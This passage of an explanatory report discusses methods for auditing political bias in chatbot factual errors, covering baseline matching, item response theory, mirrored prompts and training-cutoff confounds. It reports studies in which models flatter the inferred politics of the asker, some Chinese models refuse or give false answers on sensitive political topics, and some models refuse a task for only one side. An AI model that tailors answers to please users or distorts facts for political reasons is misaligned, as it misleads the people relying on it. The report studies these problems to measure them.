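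Twenty baseline topics is a small sample for this comparison. The 84 failures amount to 13% of the sensitive topics, and if baseline topics failed at the same rate, a sample of 20 would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. Qiu and colleagues found stronger evidence with a finer measure, which compared how many of a topic's keywords appeared in the answer with how many appeared in the reasoning. Baseline topics scored significantly higher than sensitive ones (p = 0.001 for specific events and 0.029 for general themes).

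The difference is therefore probably real, but the baseline is a poor match. It includes the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and a Nobel Prize in Physics, but also plainly political events such as the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the US Capitol riot and internet censorship in Iran, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of politics in general. It is better suited to testing whether Chinese politics gets special treatment, but the baseline events are world-famous and many of the Chinese topics probably aren't. The wording also differed, since only the sensitive prompts contained "in China".

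Some of the 646 topics provide a closer baseline. The 22 on technology and science and the 15 on the environment and rural issues also concerned China, came from the same archive and had the same wording, but DeepSeek failed on none of them. At a 13% failure rate, the chance of no failures in 37 topics is below 1%. Picking the two groups with the fewest failures out of 12 exaggerates the contrast, but the result still suggests that DeepSeek's failures depend on the subject and not just on the mention of China.

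*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the study closest to a difference-in-differences. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 conversations each. In Chinese, the Chinese models declined to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American ones at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

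The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious, they should have refused these questions about as often as the sensitive ones. Pan and Xu conclude that technology and market differences can't fully explain the gap, but they caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused it.

Their baseline is better than DeepSeek's 20 topics because all the questions concern China and begin with the same request, but the topics aren't equally well known. In Pan and Xu's published list, the less-sensitive questions cover Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while the more sensitive ones include the death of a village leader in Zhejiang and a 2009 protest in the city of Shishou. The researchers also checked that information about the less-sensitive topics was available on Baidu, a censored search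 engine. Chinese training text probably covers those topics better, so part of the remaining gap could come from missing knowledge. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when asked in English, so gaps in Chinese-language text don't fully explain the difference.

Neither study measures a lean as the formula defines it, because neither compares facts that help the Chinese government with facts that hurt it. A filter that blocked every question about Xinjiang would produce the same refusals as one that blocked only criticism of the government there. Pan and Xu's list could be used for this comparison, because it includes a question about the mass detentions in Xinjiang and another about the 2014 attack at Kunming railway station, which the government blamed on Xinjiang separatists.

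*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined GPTKB, a database of about 100 million statements from GPT-4.1, a model made by the American company OpenAI. GPTKB's makers had asked the model for facts about one subject, then about each new name in its reply, and so on. Ghosh and colleagues sampled statements at every distance from the starting subject, and another model checked them against web search results. Politics had the highest share of false statements among seven domains, at 27.3%, compared with 24.1% for sports and 17.5% for locations. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mirrors the "polarized, binary nature of political discourse".

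The data support a much weaker conclusion than that reading. The checking model could label a statement true, plausible or false, and it used "plausible" for 5.6–8.4% of statements in the other domains but for none in politics. Politics ranks third of the seven domains by the share of statements confirmed as true, with 72.7%, ahead of science (70.6%) and sports (67.5%). The audit doesn't report the number of political statements, but 8 true and 3 false out of 11 would produce exactly these percentages. If the sample was that small, the real error rate could be from about 6% to 61%.

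The domains also differ in ways unrelated to polarisation. Many political facts change with every election, and one error in the database, which doesn't clearly favour either party, names William McKinley, a president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. When Ghosh and colleagues compared the parties, they found almost the same number of positive facts per politician, 0.359 for Democrats and 0.361 for Republicans. Negative facts were very rare for both parties, though a third more common for Republicans (0.0056 per politician, against 0.0042 for Democrats). These figures describe which facts the model produced, not how often it got them wrong, so they can't be used in the formula.

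### Questions that are harder for one group

Matching by hand becomes laborious with hundreds of questions, and educational testers have a statistical alternative. Item response theory estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty b for each question from the whole table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

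A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. A question shows differential item functioning if two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Suppose two families of models both have an ability one point above a question's difficulty, but one family gets it right 73% of the time and the other 50%. The question is effectively a point harder for the second family.

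Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that researchers have mostly discussed this problem in cases where language models help to test people, rather than in tests of the models themselves. More recently, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied it in more than 100 models on translated benchmarks. They put each language on the same scale as English, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier in translation, and found that the differences came from particular questions rather than whole languages. In a political audit, matched non-political questions could serve as the anchors. The auditor would use them to estimate each model's ability, then look for models that miss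 questions favourable to one party more often than that ability predicts.

A question flagged for favouring one model family isn't necessarily evidence of bias. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for such questions on five general benchmarks, kept the half that favoured particular families least, and ranked the models again. On four benchmarks, 31–47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within a point of each other swapped places, far more than with random halves. But they warn that a question can favour a family because of real differences in capability. For example, a family trained on more American news might do better than expected on questions about both parties, which would be a topic effect.

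The method also can't detect a lean that all the models share. If every model denied attacks on Republicans too readily, the method would rate those questions as difficult. A matched non-political event gives some idea of how hard a question should be without relying on other models' answers to it.

Political uses of item response theory have so far concerned opinions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) gave 105 political statements to ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model and versions of each that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. They first estimated whether a model would take a position, then which way it leaned. The unmodified ChatGPT avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and the unmodified Llama 55.02%, while the retrained versions did so at most 12.56% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated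 models' bias by forcing them to choose. That is plausible, but ChatGPT gave few answers from which to estimate its lean, and avoidance could itself be partisan if models avoided one side's statements more often.

Political scientists have long used a related method, the ideal-point model, to place legislators on a left–right scale from their votes. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes these models as based on item response theory. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* applied the method to 43 language models, alongside members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. Many of the language models looked moderate only because their strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative positions on others. Factual errors could cancel out in the same way, so an auditor should calculate the partisan difference for each topic before averaging.

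### When the match is poor

The more closely a comparison event resembles a political killing, the more likely it is to be partly political itself. Almost any shooting in the United States can start an argument about gun laws, and the killer's immigration status or the victim's past remarks may give one party a reason to publicise the case. A fatal car crash would be less political, but a filter on violence might block the activist's killing and not the crash. One partial remedy is to have people from both parties rate the possible comparison events, and to drop any that either group thinks would help one side.

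Events are harder to match on surprise than on date or fame. A model trained before both events can estimate how likely each was, but its estimates are unlikely to distinguish reliably between a chance of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Small differences in expectation can matter a lot, as they did for the rational judge in the earlier example. If an athlete's murder was somewhat less surprising than the activist's, a model with no political lean could therefore look biased.

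A bad match for just one party can create a false lean of this size or hide a real one. Suppose the auditor had matched the Democratic activist with an obscure athlete whose killing the cautious chatbot denied 25% of the time instead of 10%. The partisan difference would have been 20 − 5 = 15 points, all of it caused by the bad match. If the auditor had made the same mistake with the Republican's match, the leaning chatbot's difference would have shrunk from 16 points to 1.

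An auditor can guard against this by choosing several matches for each political event and comparing the matches with each other. If error rates for equally suitable athletes range from 10% to 25%, a partisan difference of 16 points could easily result from which athletes the auditor picked. If the rates all fall within two or three points of each other, the choice of athletes is much less likely to explain the difference, unless all the matches for one party share the same flaw.

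## What does reversing the partisan direction of a question show?

If a chatbot denies that a Republican senator took a bribe, an auditor can ask about a Democratic senator who also took one and see whether the answer changes. Reversing the question compares the parties directly, without using non-political events as a baseline. The comparison is only as good as the match between the two questions, and auditors have built such pairs in four different ways.

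| Reversal | Example | What stays fixed | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the party or name in an invented claim | "A Republican/Democratic mayor hid a budget deficit" | All the other words | How plausible the claim sounds |
| Give one statement to different speakers | "A Republican/Democrat said that crime fell" | The statement | How likely that speaker is to say it |
| Ask opposite versions of a proposition | "Voter ID laws protect/threaten democracy" | The topic | Which side gains if the model simply agrees |
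| Pair real events that hurt each side | A bribery case in each party | The general kind of event | The evidence, the coverage and the seriousness |

Researchers can control wording most tightly when they invent the claims. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked six models which of two sentences was more plausible, when the sentences differed only in the party or leader named. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first sentence would cancel out. The models attached positive statements to Democrats 600 times and to Republicans 48 times. They attached negative statements to Republicans 580 times and to Democrats 43 times.

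The direction of the preference is clear, but the ratio is a poor measure of its strength, because a model that finds one sentence only slightly more plausible may pick it every time. The prompts contained no evidence for either sentence, so the choices mostly reflect the models' prior beliefs about each party. None of the choices was a factual error, because there was no right answer.

### Opposite versions of one proposition

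Forum AI, a company that audits how chatbots handle the news, gave four of them the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, ChatGPT changed its view to match the prompt, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both framings without endorsing either. An auditor who had used only the first prompt would have seen both ChatGPT and Grok side with the right, but with only the second, ChatGPT would have looked left-wing.

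Simple arithmetic separates the two faults. Let P be a model's agreement with the "protect" version on a scale from 0 to 100, and T its agreement with the "threaten" version. A lean to the right raises P and lowers T, whereas a habit of agreeing raises both. Subtracting the answers therefore removes the habit, and adding them removes the lean:

lean = (P − T) / 2

habit of agreeing = (P + T) / 2 − 50

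The scores below are invented.

| Model's behaviour | P | T | Lean to the right | Habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each framing | 80 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Takes the right-wing side | 80 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Does some of both | 85 | 45 | 20 | 15 |

The model in the last row is 35 points above the midpoint on the "protect" version, but only 20 of those points come from a lean. The calculation assumes the two versions are exact opposites, and these are not quite. Someone could reasonably agree with both, thinking that voter ID laws prevent fraud and also keep some eligible people from voting. An auditor should use many pairs and check that the result doesn't depend on a few of them.

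Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this method to personality and risk-taking in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Anxious people tend to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so people's average answers to the two kinds of item were negatively correlated (−0.82). Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that gave high ratings to one kind of item tended to give high ratings to the other too. Five models gave the same rating to every item.

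The correlation r can be used to estimate how much of the variation comes from response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. Under the researchers' assumptions, that share is (1 + r) / 2, or 9% for people and 84% for models on the anxiety items. Across all five personality traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. A model's apparent personality therefore depended heavily on which items a researcher used. Larger models were only slightly better, and the ten proprietary models were less affected but still had the problem.

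This is a good reason to distrust any political questionnaire in which agreeing mostly counts toward one side. It doesn't show that political leans are an illusion, because Meyer and colleagues did not test politics, and their percentages describe differences between models, which a lean shared by all 56 would hardly affect. The bias also ran in both directions, with some models favouring the low end of the scale, so a tendency to please the user can't fully explain it. In a political audit, too, the "habit of agreeing" could be negative, meaning that a model tends to disagree.

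Models' tendency to agree with the asker may also be stronger for one version of the question than for the other, which complicates the comparison. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models the same survey questions and changed only how the asker described themselves. On the 500 questions that most divided the American parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time when the asker gave no description. The share rose to 85–93% for a self-described progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% for a self-described conservative Republican. On a finer measure, the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one.

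Törnberg and Schimmel attribute much of this imbalance to the models' default assumptions about the asker. When asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, so labeling the asker a Democrat changed little. A proposition can also reveal the asker's politics, since a person who writes that voter ID laws protect democracy is probably conservative. For example, a model with no lean might start at 50 and add 16 points of agreement for a conservative-sounding proposition and 2 for a liberal-sounding one. It would score 66 and 52, and the formula would give a lean of 7 points to the right. To detect this, the auditor can repeat both versions with the asker described as a Democrat, as a Republican and not at all. If the estimated lean changes with the description, some of it is accommodation to the user.

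With factual propositions, half the difference between the two answers measures how firmly the model accepts the fact, not which way it leans. If a model gives "a gunman shot at Trump in Butler" 70 and "nobody shot at Trump in Butler" 40, the average is 55, so its habit of agreeing adds 5 points to each answer, and half the difference is 15 points. For a well-informed model, half the difference should be close to 50. Detecting a lean requires a comparison with an equally well-documented fact that favours the other party. If the model gave the two versions of that fact 90 and 20, its habit of agreeing would still add 5 points, but its acceptance would be 35 points, 20 more than for Butler.

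### Changing the speaker

An auditor can also leave a statement unchanged and vary only its stated source. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from a named country or to a language model.

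When the statements had no named source, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of writer and rater. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model, had the largest drop, at about 6 points overall and 24 on international relations.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judged each statement by the view they expected the speaker to hold. Individual answers suggest this too, although the result looks like prejudice against Chinese people. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. It said that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the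 author was American, because the statement didn't fit the American system. The wording stayed the same, but the models had in effect switched from judging the statement to judging whether it suited the speaker.

Knowing which party an ambiguous sentence came from helps a reader interpret it, so a model that changes its label when the named party changes isn't necessarily making a mistake. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that models labelled statements about immigration more positively when the prompt named the Austrian Greens or Social Democrats as the source, and more negatively when it named one of two right-wing parties. The paper reports the same pattern in human coders.

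A better version of this test for factual errors would supply evidence and ask whether a claim is true, not whether the model agrees with it. An official table showing that unemployment fell in May supports that claim equally well whether a Republican or a Democrat makes it. The test would also have each speaker make some claims that suit their party and some that embarrass it. A model that doubts Republicans on both kinds of claim distrusts the source. If it doubts them only on claims that embarrass their party, it is probably reacting to the surprise, as DeepSeek did.

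### Tests of tone and tests of fact

Most large evaluations built on paired prompts measure how a model writes about each side, not whether it gets the facts right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models, then judged whether one response was better or both were similarly helpful. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs judged similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

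These percentages don't show which side a model favoured. A model that scored 90% might have favoured the left in all the remaining pairs, or the left in half of them and the right in the other half. Factual errors also have little effect on the score. Anthropic's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, lists accuracy as one of three criteria for explanations, analysis and advice, but not as a criterion for arguments or creative writing. A model could therefore score well with two equally fluent essays even if one was full of invented statistics.

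Similar answers can be the wrong goal. Some of the prompts are requests for research that supports a position, and on some topics one position has much more research behind it. An accurate model would then give a longer and stronger answer for that position, which the grader might count as uneven.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the responses for faults such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI left out web search and noted that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct", so the test was not designed to isolate factual errors. Its models showed little bias on neutral prompts and more on emotional ones, especially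 strongly liberal ones.

That imbalance is hard to interpret because the prompts differ in more than partisan direction. The strongly liberal prompt on immigration asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. Its conservative counterpart describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. The two make different factual assumptions and concern different policies, so the liberal prompt may just be more provocative.

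In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked models to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was, using five wordings of each request, which made 1,000 pairs of prompts. One score, sentiment consistency, compares the framing of the two answers. The other, helpfulness consistency, measures how fully the model did what the prompt asked. They used both because a model can score well on either one alone without being even-handed. A model that hedges every answer has a balanced tone but gives little help, while one that argues whatever the prompt suggests is helpful but slanted each time.

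They also ran Anthropic's test on several of the same models, with strikingly different results.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

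Three models treated the two sides alike in about 90% of pairs by one standard, but had sentiment scores of only about 40% by the other. None of these figures is an error rate. The helpfulness score averages the ratings of individual answers, so it doesn't compare the sides. A model that helped only the left would score 50%, the same as a model that was half as helpful to everyone.

The training part of the study shows that developers can deliberately change a model's tone. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced framing and full answers. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. These scores don't measure whether the trained model also made fewer politically uneven factual errors.

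Swapping names in a fixed sentence can also test how a model interprets tone. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models judged the sentiment toward the politician named in each sentence. They assigned more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones, although the rest of the sentence was the same. A model that interprets text with this political lean might still report correctly who won an election.

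*PolBiX* (2025) comes much closer to a test of fact. It asked six models whether German claims were true, using pairs with the same factual content but different political connotations. Each pair was created by replacing words with milder or harsher equivalents. *PolBiX* reports that judgmental words affected the answers more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and telling them to be objective did not reduce it. So if one half of a mirrored pair uses "admitted" and the other uses "confessed", an auditor could easily mistake a reaction to harsh wording for a partisan one.

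### Events without a mirror image

Reversal works worst for denials of real events, the errors that cause the most anger. Changing "Trump" to "Harris" in a question about the Butler shooting replaces a real event with one that never happened, so a chatbot that confirms the first and denies the second is right both times. Swapping names can still produce matching false claims, such as that a gunman shot Trump in Ohio or shot Harris there, but a test also needs true claims about each side.

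Real events rarely come in equal pairs. Investigators found classified documents at the homes of both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but prosecutors charged only Trump, whom they accused of obstructing efforts to recover the documents, and a judge later dismissed the case. A chatbot that describes Trump's case as more serious may just be reporting this difference. People are no easier to match. Phan and colleagues' list pairs Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and a model could describe Fuentes more harshly because of what he has said.

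One remedy is to invent the event and put it in the prompt. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this for international conflicts. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, and then swapped the countries' roles. The scenarios were set in the future, in towns with generic names such as Eastville, so the events could not have appeared in any model's training data. Seven models classified the violation, rated its severity and argued for each country. A grading model then scored the difference between each pair of answers from 0 to 15.

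Abboud and colleagues included control pairs of either fictional countries or real ones with no salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 on pairs in conflict or tension and 2.85 on the controls, so more than half of its apparent bias appeared even where there was little reason to take sides. All seven models scored higher on the pairs in conflict or tension than on the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Rewording only the first sentence of a prompt also changed the answers considerably, though less than switching the countries did.

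Some models refused the task, or rejected the scenario as factually wrong, for only one of the two countries. This is the closest result in these paired tests to the denials that users complain about. Reasonable prior beliefs could still explain it, since a model trained on reports of Russia's invasion of Ukraine may assign a lower probability to the opposite invasion.

For American politics, an auditor could avoid this by inventing the people as well. The auditor might give the model three short news reports that a gunman fired at an invented senator in an invented town, then ask whether anyone had fired at the senator. The senator would be a Republican in half the prompts and a Democrat in the other half. To test false claims, the auditor would use another set of reports, about a rumour that police had disproved. Since only the party label changes, a consistent gap between the two halves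 would strongly suggest bias in how the model treats evidence. Finding no gap would be less conclusive, because the model might treat an unknown Republican fairly and Trump unfairly, and because the test bypasses the training data and web search, where many real errors begin.

When a question is about a real event, using several mirrors helps for the same reason that using several non-political matches does. Ideally, some mirrors are easier to get right than the original and some are harder. For a scandal that hurt Democrats, an auditor might pick two Republican scandals that were about as widely covered and as surprising, one somewhat better documented and the other somewhat worse. If the chatbot denies the Democratic scandal more often than even the worse-documented Republican one, weak documentation can't be the reason. If its denial rate for the Democratic scandal falls between its rates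 for the two Republican ones, the auditor has found no sign of a lean.

Raters from both parties can check these pairs too, before anyone sees the model's answers. They would score how serious the conduct was and how strong the evidence is, using descriptions with the names and parties removed. Some raters will still recognise famous cases, and partisans may not agree. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) compared Democrats' and Republicans' judgments of articles about real scandals in each party. The two groups typically differed by about one step on the rating scale, and differed most on the Republican scandals. An auditor could keep only the pairs that both groups rate as nearly equal, but that would probably remove many of the scandals people most want to ask about.

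## How can errors caused by the training cutoff be separated out?

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on Monday 20 January 2025. That Thursday, Meta AI was still answering that "the current president of the United States is Joe Biden", although its next sentence gave the date of Trump's swearing-in. According to Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025), Meta started an emergency procedure to fix the problem and blamed "outdated results". That explanation is plausible because four years of news coverage had referred to Biden as president, and Meta was trying to mend relations with Trump's administration, so it had little reason to deny his return.

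An auditor who only counted wrong answers by party would still have recorded an error against Republicans. Mirrored pairs don't solve this, because a pair is fair only if the model had the same chance to learn both facts.

### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

An auditor could drop every event after a model's training cutoff, which many developers publish. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against treating these dates as guarantees.

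A model can have information from up to a few months after its stated training cutoff, and the developer's standing instructions to the model can reveal later facts. The paper suggests using the release date as a safe upper limit. That suits forecasting tests, where researchers need to be sure that the model had no access to the outcome. Researchers auditing for bias instead need to be sure that the model had a fair chance to learn the fact, and the release date doesn't show that.

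Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help much either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the cutoff dates developers gave with the models' answers and with the points where the models' knowledge of the news dropped off.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
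| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

To find the breaks, they sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven a week. They rejected questions that a model could answer without the news, such as the date of a scheduled holiday. The language model that had drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. An algorithm called PELT then looked for dates at which the average score changed. In its standard form, it cuts the series of scores into segments that minimise

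sum of (score − segment average)² + β × number of breaks

Adding a break always lets the segments fit the scores better, so the penalty β stops the algorithm from adding one for every bad week.

Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024. The algorithm put breaks at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The cutoff date given by xAI, the model's developer, is therefore about right, while Grok 4's own answer was roughly a year too early.

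Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge became patchy long before it ended. Its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. In the middle period it declined to answer nearly half the questions, so an auditor who relied on the stated cutoff date would treat almost two years of patchy coverage as complete. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early breaks like the one in February 2023 come from separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine developers have their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023, which seems more likely to reflect a change in the questions or in the web text that all the developers used.

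For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial and economic news for each month since January 2023. To check whether changes in the questions were affecting newer models' scores, they also tested four older models. Those models mostly scored near the 25% expected from guessing, so the later questions had not simply become harder to guess. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy reached its low point on questions about June 2026, although OpenAI gives 30 April as the cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the stated and measured cutoffs are both June 2026, but its accuracy had been falling since October 2025. Its low point also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August for economic policy. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports similar unevenness in two small models, which were up to date on some regularly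 changing facts and behind on others.

### Controls for recency

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, asked seven models whether claims were true, allowing "Unknown" as an answer. All seven did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's macro F1, a score that gives true and false claims equal weight, fell from 70.07% to 48.74%. Its "Unknown" answers rose from 7.53% to 29%, but its verdicts on the other 71% of the newer claims were no better than guesses.

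These figures come from models that have since been replaced, and Yang and colleagues split the claims at the same calendar date for every model instead of at each model's own cutoff. They also didn't check whether the 2025 claims were harder. Still, the 21-point drop is larger than most of the partisan gaps an auditor would look for.

A more precise method is to plot the error rate against the time between each event and the model's measured cutoff, with one curve for each party. If the model has no lean, the two curves should coincide, even if one party has many more events after the cutoff. If it has a lean, the error rates would differ between parties for events at the same point relative to the cutoff. The auditor should measure the cutoff with non-political news that had similar coverage, because a model that was less likely to accept one party's facts would seem to have an earlier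 cutoff on political questions, and correcting for that cutoff would hide some of the bias.

A useful check is to ask models with different cutoffs about the same event. Without web search, GPT-4o's knowledge ends nine months before the Butler shooting of July 2024, and Grok 4's ends four months after it. If only GPT-4o denied the shooting, its cutoff would be the likely reason, but if Grok 4 denied it just as often, the cutoff could not be the whole explanation. Two versions from the same developer would make a better comparison, because GPT-4o and Grok 4 differ in many other ways.

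Researchers testing a chatbot with web search also need to run it with search off, to find out what it would answer from training alone. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, did this for people who had died or left office after the models' cutoffs. They asked each model for recommendations, such as mayors who could sign a pledge, and kept only the requests for which it named the person who had died or left office in all three runs without search. Then they turned search on. They also asked directly whether the person was still alive or in office.

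With the companies' own search tools and low reasoning effort, the median drop in accuracy from direct questions to recommendations was 40.5 points for deaths and 18.7 points for office-holders. At high effort, the drops were 27.5 and 15.0 points. Outdated answers therefore also occur outside politics, and in this test they were more common for deaths, which usually have no partisan significance. Why a system searches for one fact and not another is a separate problem.

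An auditor can also question the model about each event and drop those it has no information about. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a similar two-stage probe but kept the unfamiliar events. They first asked GPT-4o-mini when each of 20 events had happened and what it could recall about them, and judged eight to be unknown to the model. They then showed it 800 invented false claims about those eight and asked for a verdict on each claim and the basis for it. The model reported having no reliable basis for its verdict on 398 claims and using general knowledge for 370, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips.

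Both stages rely on the model's own reports, which the table of cutoffs gives good reason to doubt. The second stage also doesn't measure recency. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose cutoff falls after the events, reported having no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims in the main test, almost as many as GPT-4o-mini (108). Guo and colleagues point out that the claims had never circulated, so a model could have no basis for judging them even if it had information about the event.

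In a bias audit, such a probe could lead the auditor to drop the questions that would reveal the bias, because a model that leans against one party might also report less knowledge of that party's successes. Before dropping any questions, the auditor should compare how many events the probe would remove for each party and check the dates of those events against the measured cutoff.

### When power changes hands

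Cutoffs are especially likely to imitate bias after a change of government. Take a model whose knowledge ends in September 2024, which can't search the web and has no lean. In spring 2025, an auditor gives it 100 true claims that favour each party. The new government makes most of the political news, so 60 of the Republican claims concern events after the cutoff, compared with 20 of the Democratic ones. The model gets 5% of the older claims wrong and 60% of the newer ones, whichever party they favour:

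Republican claims: 40 × 5% + 60 × 60% = 38 errors

Democratic claims: 80 × 5% + 20 × 60% = 16 errors

The 22-point gap comes entirely from the dates of the claims, and it disappears if the auditor compares only claims from the same period. But splitting by date doesn't work for questions about who holds office now, because an outdated answer is wrong only if the office has changed hands.

| Question in February 2025 | Correct answer | Likely answer from September 2024 knowledge |
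|---|---|---|
| Who is president? | Donald Trump, Republican | Joe Biden |
| Which party controls the Senate? | Republicans | Democrats |
| Which party controls the House? | Republicans | Republicans |
| Who is governor of Pennsylvania? | Josh Shapiro, Democrat | Josh Shapiro |

All four questions are about the same month, yet both likely errors are against Republicans. The House question helps to show whether bias or the cutoff is the cause, because its answer favours Republicans but has not changed since the cutoff. A model biased against facts favourable to Republicans should sometimes get it wrong, while a model that is only out of date should get it right. The auditor therefore has to match questions on whether the answer has changed since the cutoff, as well as on date.

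When an office-holder is replaced by someone from the same party, a model's errors show how often it misses a change that benefits neither party. In January 2025, Republican John Curtis replaced fellow Republican Mitt Romney as a senator from Utah, and Democrat Angela Alsobrooks replaced fellow Democrat Ben Cardin in Maryland. A model that was only out of date should miss the two changes about equally often, provided they were equally well covered and easy to predict.

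AI assistants have also given outdated answers about leadership changes that involved no American party. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested four assistants for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The Jakarta Post's *AI not a reliable source of news, EU media study says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes answers that named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over, and others that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. These cases make outdated data a more credible explanation for Meta AI's answer about Biden, but they are individual examples and don't show how often such errors occur.

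The German change replaced a centre-left leader with a centre-right one, so an auditor should pair it with a change in the other direction. South Korea is a reasonable choice, since the liberal Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 after the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was removed. An example within the United States is Virginia, where the Democrat Abigail Spanberger succeeded the Republican Glenn Youngkin as governor in January 2026.

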